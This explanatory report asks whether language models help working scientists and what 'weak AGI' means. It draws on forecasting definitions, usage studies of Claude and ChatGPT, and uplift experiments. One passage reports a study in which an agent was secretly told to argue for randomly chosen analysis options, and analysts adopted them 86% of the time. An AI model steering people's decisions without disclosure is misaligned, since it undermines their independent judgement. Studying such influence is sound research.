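# Are language models useful to working scientists, and what should "weak AGI" mean?

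## What do "useful to scientists" and "weak AGI" mean?

Weak AGI is a proposed stage of artificial intelligence (AI) below artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. Forecasters use the term when they predict the timing of AI progress, and people now disagree about whether existing systems have reached this stage or passed it. Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, was basically AGI. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed and called for clearer milestones. Part of the wider argument is about science, because systems nearly as capable as people should be useful to working scientists.

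### The basic terms

The systems in dispute are language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer, write and reason in words and code. Binz, Alaniz and colleagues explain in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025) that a language model is a statistical model that predicts the next token (such as a word or a single character) of a given text. The model adds that token to the text, predicts the one after it, and continues until the answer is complete. A chemist who pastes in a clumsy paragraph and asks for a clearer one is using a language model in its simplest form.

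Scientists disagree about what follows from this mechanism. Binz and colleagues invited four groups to debate it. One group (Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West) argued that a language model captures how word forms are distributed in text but misses the information a reader would take from them. They expected other technologies to serve scientists better. Eric Schulz's group compared the model to a knowledgeable research assistant who can do excellent work but also makes mistakes, so the ordinary rules of scientific checking apply. The debate was based on models from 2023 and 2024, and its examples of failure are out of date. For example, the best models then could not multiply two four-digit numbers without writing code, whereas GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. But the two groups also disagreed about how far scientists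 can judge fluent text at all, and better models alone do not settle that question.

An agent is a language model that carries out a multi-step task using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a database. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. In *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), Anthropic described a laboratory version with a coordinating agent and more than 60 ready-made skills and connectors for genomics and other fields. It can go through the literature, run an analysis and refine the figures, and it records how it made each output.

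A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing AI systems with each other or with humans. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) likens benchmarks to student exams, and many are lists of questions with known answers. BioMysteryBench, a bioinformatics benchmark described in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Predicts 4 Ways AI Will Advance Scientific Discovery* (2026), is closer to laboratory work because the model has to analyse real datasets.

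Uplift is the difference between what a researcher achieves with the AI system and what the same researcher would have achieved without it. If an economist cleans a dataset in two days with a model and would have needed five days alone, the uplift is three days. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe both times for the same person on the same job.

Comparing users of the models with non-users is a poor way to estimate uplift, since the keenest and best-funded researchers may take up new tools first and would have worked faster anyway. A randomized experiment avoids this problem by assigning access at random. The two groups then differ on average only in their access, so the gap between their average times is an estimate of the average uplift from access. Anthropic is running such an experiment with quantitative social scientists and its coding agent, Claude Code, as part of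 a study that began with a survey of 1,260 of these scientists.

### Four claims about usefulness

Someone who calls language models useful to scientists may mean that scientists use them, or that the models save time, improve results, or can do research alone. These claims are easy to confuse.

A scientist can use a language model without saving any time. Suppose a biologist measures the activity of thousands of genes in drug-treated and untreated cells, and asks a model to write the code that finds which genes the drug affected. The code runs without an error message but swaps the labels of two samples. She notices that the activity of a gene she knows well has changed in the wrong direction, and spends two days finding out why, which is as long as it would have taken her to write the code herself.

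If the code is right the first time, she saves those two days. Her list of genes is the same one her own code would have produced, so her paper will contain the same findings, only sooner. To improve the science, the model would have to add something she would have left out, such as a correction for half of each group of samples having been sequenced on a different day. That correction could remove false leads from her list. Even then, the model would not have done the research alone, because she chose the drug, grew the cells, asked the question and will decide whether to believe the answer.

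The claims also don't form a hierarchy in which each one includes those below it. For example, a model that suggests an extra control experiment could improve a paper but add a month to its author's work.

Use is the easiest of the four to document, because AI companies hold the records. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models.

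To estimate time saved, the same OpenAI project surveyed scientists. The 251 who responded estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI, for work of the same quality, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). This speed-up is self-reported, not measured. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such figures, arguing that people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge it worse. About 45% of the survey respondents also said that they had to spend time afterwards checking or correcting the model's answers. The biologist spent two days on this kind of checking.

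The 1.9 estimate holds quality fixed, so it is not evidence of better results. Zhicheng Lin, who studies the practice of science at Yonsei University in South Korea, was surprised that the scientists in the OpenAI study used AI more to work faster and to develop and scale up ideas than to make their findings more accurate, according to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT* (2026).

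People disagree about what it means for AI to do research alone. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had found an unusual enzyme system in viral DNA "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, but biologists had picked the database and told the agents which family of enzymes to look for. A doctoral student might get about that much direction from a supervisor. Whether the agents worked alone depends on whether choosing the question is part of the research, and most scientists would say it is a large part.

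All four claims concern a researcher and a piece of work, and none implies that science as a whole moves faster. Liao and colleagues point out that gains in some tasks may do little for overall progress while other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. If the biologist's cells need three weeks to grow, she still has to wait three weeks, even if the analysis is instant.

### How "weak AGI" got its name

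People answer a forecasting question by giving probabilities for a future event, or for the date it will happen, so that someone can later compare their forecasts with the outcome. This comparison requires resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine when and how the question is settled. Without them, two forecasters who agree on every fact can still disagree about who was right.

A prediction market titled *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had this problem. Its creator would settle it by whether "industry experts" agreed that weak AGI had been reached. One user refused to bet on those terms, objecting that industry experts are biased. Another bet against it because of two specific requirements in a different website's definition, so the two users were in effect considering different questions.

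The best-known definition of weak AGI comes from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The question now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Metaculus, 2020) opened on 18 January 2020. Its original version, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, asked about AGI without the qualifier "weakly". Because AGI is hard to define precisely, the original version requires a single system to pass four tests: a conversation test, a set of language puzzles, a school mathematics exam and an Atari game. It describes this as "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than the one in another Metaculus question, about whether machines could match humans in an adversarial test. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote.

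By early 2023 the wording had changed to "weakly general AI system", as a copy headed *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* shows, but the four tests were the same. What forecasters now call weak AGI is exactly what the same question had earlier called AGI. The word "weak" was added later to acknowledge that the tests fall short of the bigger idea.

Metaculus has separate questions on when the first weakly general and the first general AI systems will arrive. In 2026 forecasters' central estimates were September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one. Forecasters there also estimate the time between "(weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than people, and their central estimate was 28 months. Weak AGI has thus become an intermediate stage from which forecasters measure the time to later ones.

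### Weak AI and narrow AI are different things

"Weak" had an older use in the philosophy of AI. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, distinguished two views of what computers can contribute to the study of the mind. Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool that lets psychologists state and test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI holds that a suitably programmed computer is a mind and literally understands things. Searle did not object to weak AI. To argue against strong AI, he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The man's written answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer only follows rules of this kind, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

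Searle's distinction is about understanding, while the one between weak AGI and AGI is about performance. The man in the room performs perfectly without understanding. By Searle's argument, a machine could pass all four of Metaculus' tests, and much harder ones, and still have no mind. The conversation test is a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person. Searle offered the room partly as a reason to doubt that such a test shows understanding.

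Narrow AI is a system built for one task. Many people use the phrase as a synonym for weak AI, but Wikipedia's *Weak AI* (2022) gives Apple's assistant Siri as an example of narrow AI that is not weak AI in the traditional sense, since it does not implement any part of a mind. The term AGI came from the contrast between narrow and general. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that it caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had lost sight of its original goal. They were reacting to projects like Deep Blue, a computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing except play chess. A weak AGI, by contrast, would handle a wide range of tasks, each to a modest standard.

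### Why a label for AI and the usefulness of AI belong together

The standard for weak AGI is modest enough that a system could meet it and still be useless to a molecular biologist. Metaculus set its four tests at a level that "a typical college-educated human" could easily manage, and most college-educated humans would be of little help to her. Moreover, as Mitchell told Scientific American, a machine that gets a certain score on a human exam cannot necessarily do what a person with that score could do. David Rein of the evaluation group METR told Science News in 2025 that benchmark results are reasonable for comparing models but reveal little about what the models can do in the real world.

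A tool can also be useful without being general. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, cannot hold a conversation or sit a school exam. But it earned the company's head, Demis Hassabis, a share of a Nobel prize in 2024 (The Economist, *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, 2026).

The two subjects are still worth studying together. A research project calls for reading, calculation, writing, planning and the judgement to drop an idea that is not working. A model that helped with all of these in many fields would have shown a breadth of ability that four fixed tests can hardly measure.

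### What scientists have at the end of 2026

Scientists can use general models such as GPT-6, Claude and Gemini 4 through a chat window, and coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code write and run programs for them. The developers of these models also offer versions made for research, such as Claude Science and GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI provides GPT-Rosalind, a life-science model, to qualified research organisations for work such as genomics and drug discovery. In October 2026 Google gave European researchers direct access to specialised tools, including AlphaFold 3 for molecular structures and AlphaGenome, according to Mehr News' *محققان اروپایی به هوش مصنوعی پیشرفته گوگل دسترسی یافتند* (2026).

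Price is less of a barrier than it might be. OpenAI plans free access for more than 200,000 researchers, and 20,000 from 33 countries had joined its pilot by mid-November, 智东西 reported. In *Claude for Life Sciences*, Anthropic wrote that scientists had until recently used its models for individual tasks, such as summarising papers or writing code for statistical analysis. It said it now wanted the models to support the whole process from early discovery to a commercial product.

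## Which parts of their work do scientists give to language models?

Anthropic and OpenAI both published usage studies in the first week of November 2026. Both studies used records of real conversations, which are a better guide to behaviour than questionnaires because few people remember what they typed two months ago. Writing ranks near the top in both studies. They differ on how much data analysis scientists give to the models, probably partly because the two firms counted differently.

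### How the two firms counted

Anthropic studied tasks, using 207,049 sessions from August and September 2026 in which someone was doing scientific research with Claude. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, reports that 128,914 sessions came from the chat window and Cowork, a tool for general office work, and 78,135 came from Claude Code. Anthropic included only personal accounts and, for Claude Code, only sessions in which a person took part. The sample therefore excludes scientists working through a university's or company's account and programs that call the model automatically. Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists.

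OpenAI's study, by Liao and colleagues, covered 1,819 scientists who had all joined a programme that gives researchers at selected institutions free use of the firm's best models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes the programme. The scientists were postdoctoral researchers and faculty members in seven fields, including biology, engineering and mathematics but not medicine or the social sciences. They sent more than 580,000 scientific messages, or about 320 each. Because its subjects came from this programme, OpenAI can be fairly sure that they are scientists, whereas Anthropic knows only that a session looked like research and could have come from a student working on an ambitious thesis.

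Both firms measured how their own customers use their products, and Liao, Shan and Chatterji are all affiliated with OpenAI. The scientists also selected themselves, by subscribing to Claude or applying for free ChatGPT, so neither study can be used to estimate what fraction of all scientists use AI. Self-selection affects the comparison between tasks less, because an enthusiast still has to decide whether to ask for help with a paragraph or with a hypothesis.

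Outsiders can't easily repeat this work. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few laboratories hold most of the data on real use. Other researchers can read the laboratories' reports, which often address questions the laboratories chose, or use public datasets, which over-represent casual conversations. Anthropic has tried a compromise in which three outside groups designed studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups did the analysis.

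### How software labels conversations that nobody reads

Scientists paste unpublished results into these systems, so neither firm had people read the messages. Both instead used a classifier, here a language model instructed to sort texts into fixed categories.

Anthropic's version uses two classifiers. The first labels the transcript of each session as scientific research or not. The second assigns each research session to one field, one subfield and one task. When a chemist asks Claude to remove faulty readings from a spreadsheet, for example, Anthropic keeps the labels "chemistry" and "data cleaning" and extracts nothing about the readings. It publishes a figure only if enough different accounts contributed to it.

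The list of tasks comes from SciNet, a database of what researchers do. Lukas Althoff, a lead author on Anthropic's study, built it with Cristian Alamos, modeling it on O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. According to Althoff's *SciNet* (2026), language models wrote the task statements, working down from broad fields to narrow topics. Althoff and Alamos then checked the list against thousands of papers and a public collection of laboratory protocols. The version in Anthropic's study has 7,262 tasks in 318 subfields and includes an estimate of the hours a researcher spends on each task in a year.

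To test the classifier, Anthropic ran it on 5,000 synthetic transcripts, each written to fit a known label. It chose the right field for 83%, the right subfield for 74% and the right task for 69%. About half of the transcripts contained the wording of their label, which made them easier to classify. Without those, task accuracy fell to 64%. Real sessions change subject more often than synthetic ones, so accuracy on them may be lower still.

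The effect of an error rate of about three in ten depends on how Anthropic uses the labels. Anthropic grouped the thousands of tasks into eight broad categories, so if the classifier mistakes drafting a methods section for revising one, the session still counts as writing. Anthropic also repeated its analysis with only the roughly 60% of sessions for which the classifier had output high confidence, and the main correlations moved by no more than 0.04. The results for categories and fields therefore look fairly solid, but a figure for any single task deserves more caution.

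Some labels can also be checked against an independent record. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier's labels with an automatic log of whether any lines of code had changed. The log showed changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. There is no similar log of whether someone formed a hypothesis. OpenAI's labels have been checked less. Al Bayan reports that outside researchers criticised OpenAI's study because no human had verified the classifier's output.

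### Analysis and writing lead, data gathering lags

Anthropic compared each category's share of sessions with its share of research time, which SciNet estimates. Scientists spend far more time on some tasks than on others, so a raw count of sessions would be hard to interpret.

| Category of task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
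| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| The other four categories together | 20.7% | 18.6% | 20.3% |

Writing makes up twice as large a share of scientists' use of Claude's chat window and Cowork as it does of their working time. Data gathering makes up less than half as large a share of their use as of their time. Drafting a manuscript was the most common task in both Claude (18.6% of sessions) and Claude Code (11.1%).

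Anthropic left teaching, reviewing and other duties out of "research time". SciNet estimates that these take up 63.4% of a researcher's hours. In a 40-hour week, that leaves between 14 and 15 hours for research, of which about four go to data analysis and one to ideas. The table would not include any hours Claude may save a professor on marking.

The percentages in each column add up to 100, so they show how scientists divide their use of Claude, not how much they use it. If every scientist used Claude ten times as much for everything, the table would be the same.

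In OpenAI's results, by contrast, reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Zhicheng Lin, the Yonsei researcher who commented on the study, thought that scientists were still making limited use of the model for data and software. The firm's earlier figures show a similar pattern. In January, OpenAI (2026) counted 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, from about 1.3 million users, including students and engineers. Technical writing made up 20.5% of the requests, searching for information 11%, and doing or correcting calculations 5.4%, according to Info Data's *Ma cosa chiedono gli scienziati all'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) also ranked writing first and analysis last.

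It seems safe to conclude that analysing data and handling text are both major uses of language models among scientists, and that which is more common depends on the tool. The firms' results differ partly because they counted different things. Someone who discusses a paper in ten short questions sends ten messages, whereas a single message can start an hour of analysis by an agent, so counting messages gives more weight to conversation. The products also differ. Claude Code is designed to write and run programs, so we should expect analysis to dominate there. In Claude's ordinary sessions, analysis and writing are almost level.

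Al Bayan reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to evaluate or review manuscripts, although some journals restrict or ban such tools in peer review. Most journals allow authors to write with AI if they disclose it, but Sebastian Porsdam Mann, who studies research ethics at the University of Copenhagen, said that many authors don't disclose it. Counting the disclosures in published papers would therefore underestimate how much scientists use the models for writing.

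### Why the most important tasks get the least help

The 528 scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for research results, followed by data gathering. These are the two categories where AI use falls furthest below the research time spent on them. The respondents were mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, so unfamiliarity with the tools probably doesn't explain the gap. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), they said they used AI most for analysis and writing, which matched the session records.

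Scientists make little use of language models for data gathering, mainly because a model cannot draw blood, feed mice or collect water from a lake. Use was lowest for tasks such as collecting clinical and biochemical data, but could be considerable for purely digital ones, such as gathering data online. The survey included many life scientists, which probably also pushed data gathering up the ranking, since mathematicians, for example, gather hardly any data.

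EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports several possible explanations for the low figure for ideas. Some scientists prefer to think up their own hypotheses, and some consider current models weak at it. The study also gives each session only one task label, so a data analysis session that also produces a hypothesis counts only as data analysis. Ideas often come up that way, when a graph looks wrong and someone wonders why. The 4.2% is therefore likely to be an underestimate, though nobody knows by how much. In a separate sample of sessions with Claude Science, the share was 8%, slightly more than the share of research time that scientists spend on ideas.

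More than two-thirds of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to generate and refine ideas, as UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* reports. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, because OpenAI's is a share of people and Anthropic's is a share of sessions. A physicist who asks for a research idea once and sends 300 messages about wording and code belongs to the two-thirds, but adds almost nothing to the share of requests about ideas. Together, the figures suggest that most scientists in these samples have tried the models for ideas but make most of their requests about other things.

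### Who proposes and who refines

Liao and colleagues looked more closely at how scientists and the model divide this work, and distinguished two stages. Scientists who are still exploring and have no definite question often ask the model to propose what to investigate. Once they are turning a direction into a specific research question, they typically supply the question or idea and ask the model to improve or criticise it.

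An ecologist starting a project on urban birds might ask ChatGPT for a dozen topics that few people have studied, and choose noise from the list. A week later she might come back with her own question, whether blackbirds near airports sing earlier in the morning, and ask what could go wrong with it. The model influences both steps, but in the second it is responding to her idea.

Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on research integrity, warned that scientists who use language models to look for ideas could end up concentrating on popular topics, and Liao and colleagues raise the same concern. The literature that models are trained on contains more about subjects that many people already study. If thousands of ecologists ask for neglected topics and receive similar lists, those topics will not stay neglected. Records of who proposed an idea cannot show whether this is happening, because they do not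 show how similar the ideas are or whether they are good.

On average, scientists followed up about one-third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for greater scientific expertise. Lecoq, one of three scientists whom The Scientist interviewed about Claude Science, gave literature review as an example of work that needs such attention. A human reviewer weighs the quality of each paper as well as counting how many support an idea. Lecoq could get the model to do this to some extent with instructions, but thought it needed more work.

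Scientists may have checked the other two-thirds of answers by running the code, looking up the reference or asking a colleague, with no record in the chat. They may also have given up and done the job themselves. A follow-up can be a request for more detail after a good first answer rather than a correction.

### Use rises with what the models can do

Anthropic also compared scientists' use of Claude for each task with a score for how capable AI should in theory be at that task. Tasks in the top fifth of the scores appeared in Claude sessions about twice as often as expected from their share of research time, and about four times as often in Claude Code. Scientists hardly used the models for tasks in the bottom fifth, which contains most of the physical tasks.

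SciNet also rates each task for its suitability for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Anthropic examined this suitability as one factor behind capability. The method works best when software can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded, as it can for a program that computes an average. A hypothesis about the cause of a disease may take ten years to test, which makes it a poor training exercise.

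This pattern is some of the better evidence that scientists use the models because they are useful. Scientists acting on fashion or curiosity would have less reason to concentrate their requests where the models are strongest. However, a language model produced the capability scores and language models labelled the sessions. 박 cautions that language models generated most of the study's key measures. If the scores and labels contain the same errors about which tasks suit a computer, the match could look closer than it is.

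A record of use shows that a scientist expected an answer to be worth the trouble of asking. If she keeps using the model week after week, the answers have probably been worth it often enough. This inference is a little stronger for people who pay than for the people in OpenAI's sample, who got the service free and risked only their time.

The number of messages is a poor measure of how much the model helped, though. A chemist who gets working code at the first attempt sends one message, while one who spends all evening trying to fix broken code may send forty. Sessions also vary enormously in value, and ten spent polishing sentences may matter less to a paper than one that catches a mislabelled sample. Usage records alone are not enough to measure uplift.

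### Computing fields use the models most

Fields with more researchers tended to have more Claude sessions. The correlation between a field's share of the world's researchers and its share of Claude sessions was 0.79 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Computer science had the largest share of sessions at 11.9%, followed by engineering at 8.4% and medicine at 7.7%.

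Relative to their numbers, computer scientists, mathematicians, statisticians and social scientists used Claude a lot. Chemists, who work at the bench, and medical researchers, who spend much of their time with patients, used it less. Claude Code use was far more uneven across fields. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of researchers worldwide, but their field accounted for 32.7% of Claude Code research sessions. Anthropic assigned sessions by research subject, so a geneticist's code counted as genetics, not computer science.

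Within computing, AI and machine learning stands out. About 1.2% of researchers work in this subfield, yet it accounted for 5.0% of Claude sessions and 15.2% of Claude Code sessions. A noticeable part of the scientific use in these statistics is therefore AI research. People in the subfield know the tools unusually well and work almost entirely on computers, so their experience is a poor guide to what a marine biologist can expect. But computational biology and computational neuroscience also showed heavy use, which suggests that how researchers work matters more than their subject. Robotics ranked high as well, even though its researchers deal with physical machines.

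### Trying a chatbot and adopting an agent

Usage records leave out everyone who does not use the product, but surveys can include them. Elsevier, a scientific publisher, surveyed 2,999 researchers and clinicians in 123 countries between December 2023 and February 2024. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI is already firmly anchored in science, according to survey*, 37% of the researchers used AI for work, compared with 26% of the clinicians. The most common reason for not using it was lack of time to learn the tools.

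Two years later, reported use was higher, at least among quantitative social scientists. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) describes a survey of 1,260 of them, conducted in February and March 2026 before a randomized experiment. In it, 81% said they had used generative AI in their research. The rise from 37% probably exaggerates the change, because Anthropic asked whether people had ever used generative AI. It also recruited them for a study that offered access to a paid Claude account, which would appeal to people curious about AI.

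Even in this receptive group, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The question covered only agents that run from the command line, so the true share using any agent was somewhat higher. The differences between groups were large:

- 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists used coding agents, but only 6% of public health researchers and 4% of education researchers.
- Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them, and less than half that proportion of tenured professors.
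- Researchers with typically male names used them at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names, and the gap remained within the same discipline and career stage.
- Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use them than others.

These gaps were all wider than the corresponding gaps in general AI use. Asking a chatbot to fix a paragraph takes no preparation, but using an agent of this kind requires some comfort with code and a project that is mostly code.

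The social scientists' most common use was writing code to analyse data, which 97% of agent users and 77% of other AI users reported. Editing prose came next, followed by advice on methods and background on earlier research. Only a third of AI users had ever used a model to draft prose, yet drafting a manuscript was the most common task in the session records from later in the year. Those records cover different people, and habits may have changed in six months. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to admit using a model for drafting, and the classifier may label some sessions as drafting that the author would call editing.

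Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers, who ran the survey, also asked what people had produced in the previous six months. Users of coding agents had started about 10% more empirical projects than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, and had posted about 75% more working papers, which are drafts that researchers circulate before a journal accepts them. They had not submitted more new papers to journals. Agents may help more with starting projects than with finishing them, or the papers may not have been ready yet, since most users had adopted agents only recently. The early adopters may also have been more productive to begin with. The survey did not measure quality, and respondents were cautious about it, with 70% more optimistic that AI would help people write publishable papers than that it would improve their field.

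## How much do the models speed up research when the effect is measured?

In trials that measured speed, people with AI tools took from 50% less time than usual to 19% more. Most of the participants were software developers, and researchers have timed very few scientists working on their own projects. Scientists' own estimates are higher. They usually say they work about twice as fast with AI, or faster.

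### Why uplift needs a comparison group

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment in which 61 analysts had to decide whether a fictional advice service for farms was worth expanding. The 50 who used Claude Code took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 minutes for the 11 who worked without an agent. Serious mistakes in method were also much rarer with the agent (3 of 50 analysts, against 6 of 11).

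The work took over a quarter less time with the agent, but these figures don't show how much of the 25-minute gap the agent caused. The 11 who worked without it had chosen to do so and had less experience on average, so they would probably have been slower and made more mistakes anyway.

Assigning the agent at random would have avoided this problem. A survey can compare users with non-users of the same discipline and career stage, as Anthropic did with social scientists, but researchers can only adjust for what they asked about. Random assignment balances everything else too, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. Statisticians can estimate how large those differences might be, and they usually report this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

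Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, who ran the farm experiment, did randomize the agent's advice. At each of four decisions about method, they picked one of two reasonable options at random and had the agent argue for it, without telling the analyst. Analysts took the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents sway analysts' choices but weak evidence that they save analysts time.

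People surveyed about how much AI speeds up their work have to estimate how long the job would have taken without it. A bigger sample doesn't correct the error if most people's estimates are off in the same direction.

### A global experiment with AI feedback on papers

The largest randomized experiment with working scientists tested comments on their drafts. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, started with 34,340 papers posted between January and June 2024 on arXiv, a website for papers that journals have not yet reviewed. They randomly assigned the papers within each of 150 fields to a treatment or control group.

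Authors in the treatment group received one email, in June or August 2024, with a private link to comments on their paper from a system built on a language model. The comments included a review, suggestions for other titles and a grammar check. Authors in the control group received nothing. Wang and colleagues dropped 3,320 papers whose authors had already posted a new version before the emails went out. That left 15,542 papers in the treatment group and 15,478 in the control group, with 45,466 authors in 133 countries and regions.

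The main outcome was the number of new versions that authors posted in the month after the email. The average was 0.039 per paper in the control group and 0.044 in the treatment group, an increase of 12.55%. The feedback led to about one extra revision for every 200 papers, or fewer than 80 in the whole treatment group.

Feedback probably made authors revise more, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The p-value was below 0.05, which means that a difference this big would appear less than one time in twenty if the feedback had no effect. A rough calculation from the group sizes, assuming that hardly any paper had more than one revision, puts the true increase between 1% and 24%.

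The second outcome was whether authors used language models more in later papers. Wang and colleagues ran AI-detection software on the abstracts that authors posted over the following year, and included only authors whose earlier writing showed little sign of AI. The software attributed 15.0% of the text to language models in the treatment group and 14.2% in the control group. Such software makes many mistakes, but random assignment should spread them evenly between the groups.

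Both effects were clearest among authors who may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments:

| Papers or authors | Increase in revisions | Increase in later use of language models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.6% | 5.3% |
| No contacted author in an English-speaking country | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Few references in the paper | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Low h-index (few well-cited papers) | 20.2% | 7.0% |
| Early career | 18.9% | 6.2% |

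For the opposite groups, such as senior authors, the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. This doesn't necessarily mean that the groups differ, because an effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in the other even if the true effects are similar, particularly when the overall effect is barely significant.

Another problem is that the control group received no email, and any email about a paper might remind its author to fix something. Wang and colleagues considered sending the control group an email without comments, but expected people to treat it as spam. They point out that, in an exploratory comparison, authors who were sent comments made somewhat more substantive changes than the control group, but about as many changes to grammar and formatting. On the other hand, the averages include people who never opened the link, so the effect on authors who read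 the comments was probably larger.

The experiment shows that some scientists found comments from an early 2024 model worth acting on. Nobody assessed whether the revised versions were better. Revising is also extra work, so the experiment cannot show that AI makes research faster.

Authors are much more enthusiastic when asked directly. Two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, offered authors feedback from a Google AI tool in 2026. According to *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), 92.1% of participants called it helpful, and 35.4% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Participants had opted in and got comments from a newer system, so the high ratings don't contradict the small effect of an unrequested email. But the conferences had no comparison group, and a careful colleague might have found the same gaps.

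### How much faster scientists say they are

The scientists in OpenAI's survey put their overall speed-up at about 1.9 times. They estimated that programming would take about three times as long without AI and coming up with ideas about twice as long, Al Bayan reports. About half predicted that AI could bring some discoveries forward by three to six years.

Other groups reported similar or higher numbers. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes climate scientists who wrote an assessment report with an AI assistant. All of them said it had at least doubled their speed, and 31% said it made them more than ten times as fast, but none fully trusted it. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who reported a median speed-up of 3 times but thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

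These two answers can both be honest, because people change what they work on when some tasks start to take less time. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes the uplift on someone's old tasks, the uplift on their new tasks and the uplift in value.

Suppose an ecologist works 40 hours a week and spends eight of them on two charts, at four hours each. With a model, a chart takes half an hour. She could now finish her old week's work in 33 hours, so she is about 1.2 times as fast on her old tasks. She spends the seven hours she saves on 12 more charts and an extra hour of fieldwork. Without the model, this new week would take her 89 hours, or 2.2 times as long. But she didn't make those 12 charts before because they weren't worth four hours each to her, so the gain in value lies somewhere between 1.2 and 2.2. If a survey asks her how long this week's work would have taken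 without AI, she will answer 89 hours, which gives the higher figure.

The gain also depends on how much of the working week the faster tasks take up. In a worked example, METR (2026) calculated that an 80% time saving on tasks that make up about 11% of all work would raise output by around 17%. METR thought this estimate was probably too high, because the requests people bring to Claude may not be typical of the wider tasks they belong to.

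METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey. METR suspects they were thinking of the results of its earlier timing study.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers working on projects they already knew well. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them roughly 20% faster.

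The slowdown was measured with models from early 2025, which are long out of date, so it doesn't show how GPT-6 or Claude affects anyone's speed now. The misjudgment is more relevant to the surveys, because skilled people estimating their own speed on familiar work thought they were faster when they were slower. Better models may now make people faster, as they believe, without improving their ability to judge their own speed.

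Experienced developers on familiar projects may also have had the least to gain. Three trials in companies, with 4,867 developers in total, found that access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) reports that the gains were larger for less experienced developers. Many scientists write code without training as programmers, so the company trials may be closer to their situation. However, the developers in those trials had colleagues and procedures for catching mistakes, which doctoral students often lack.

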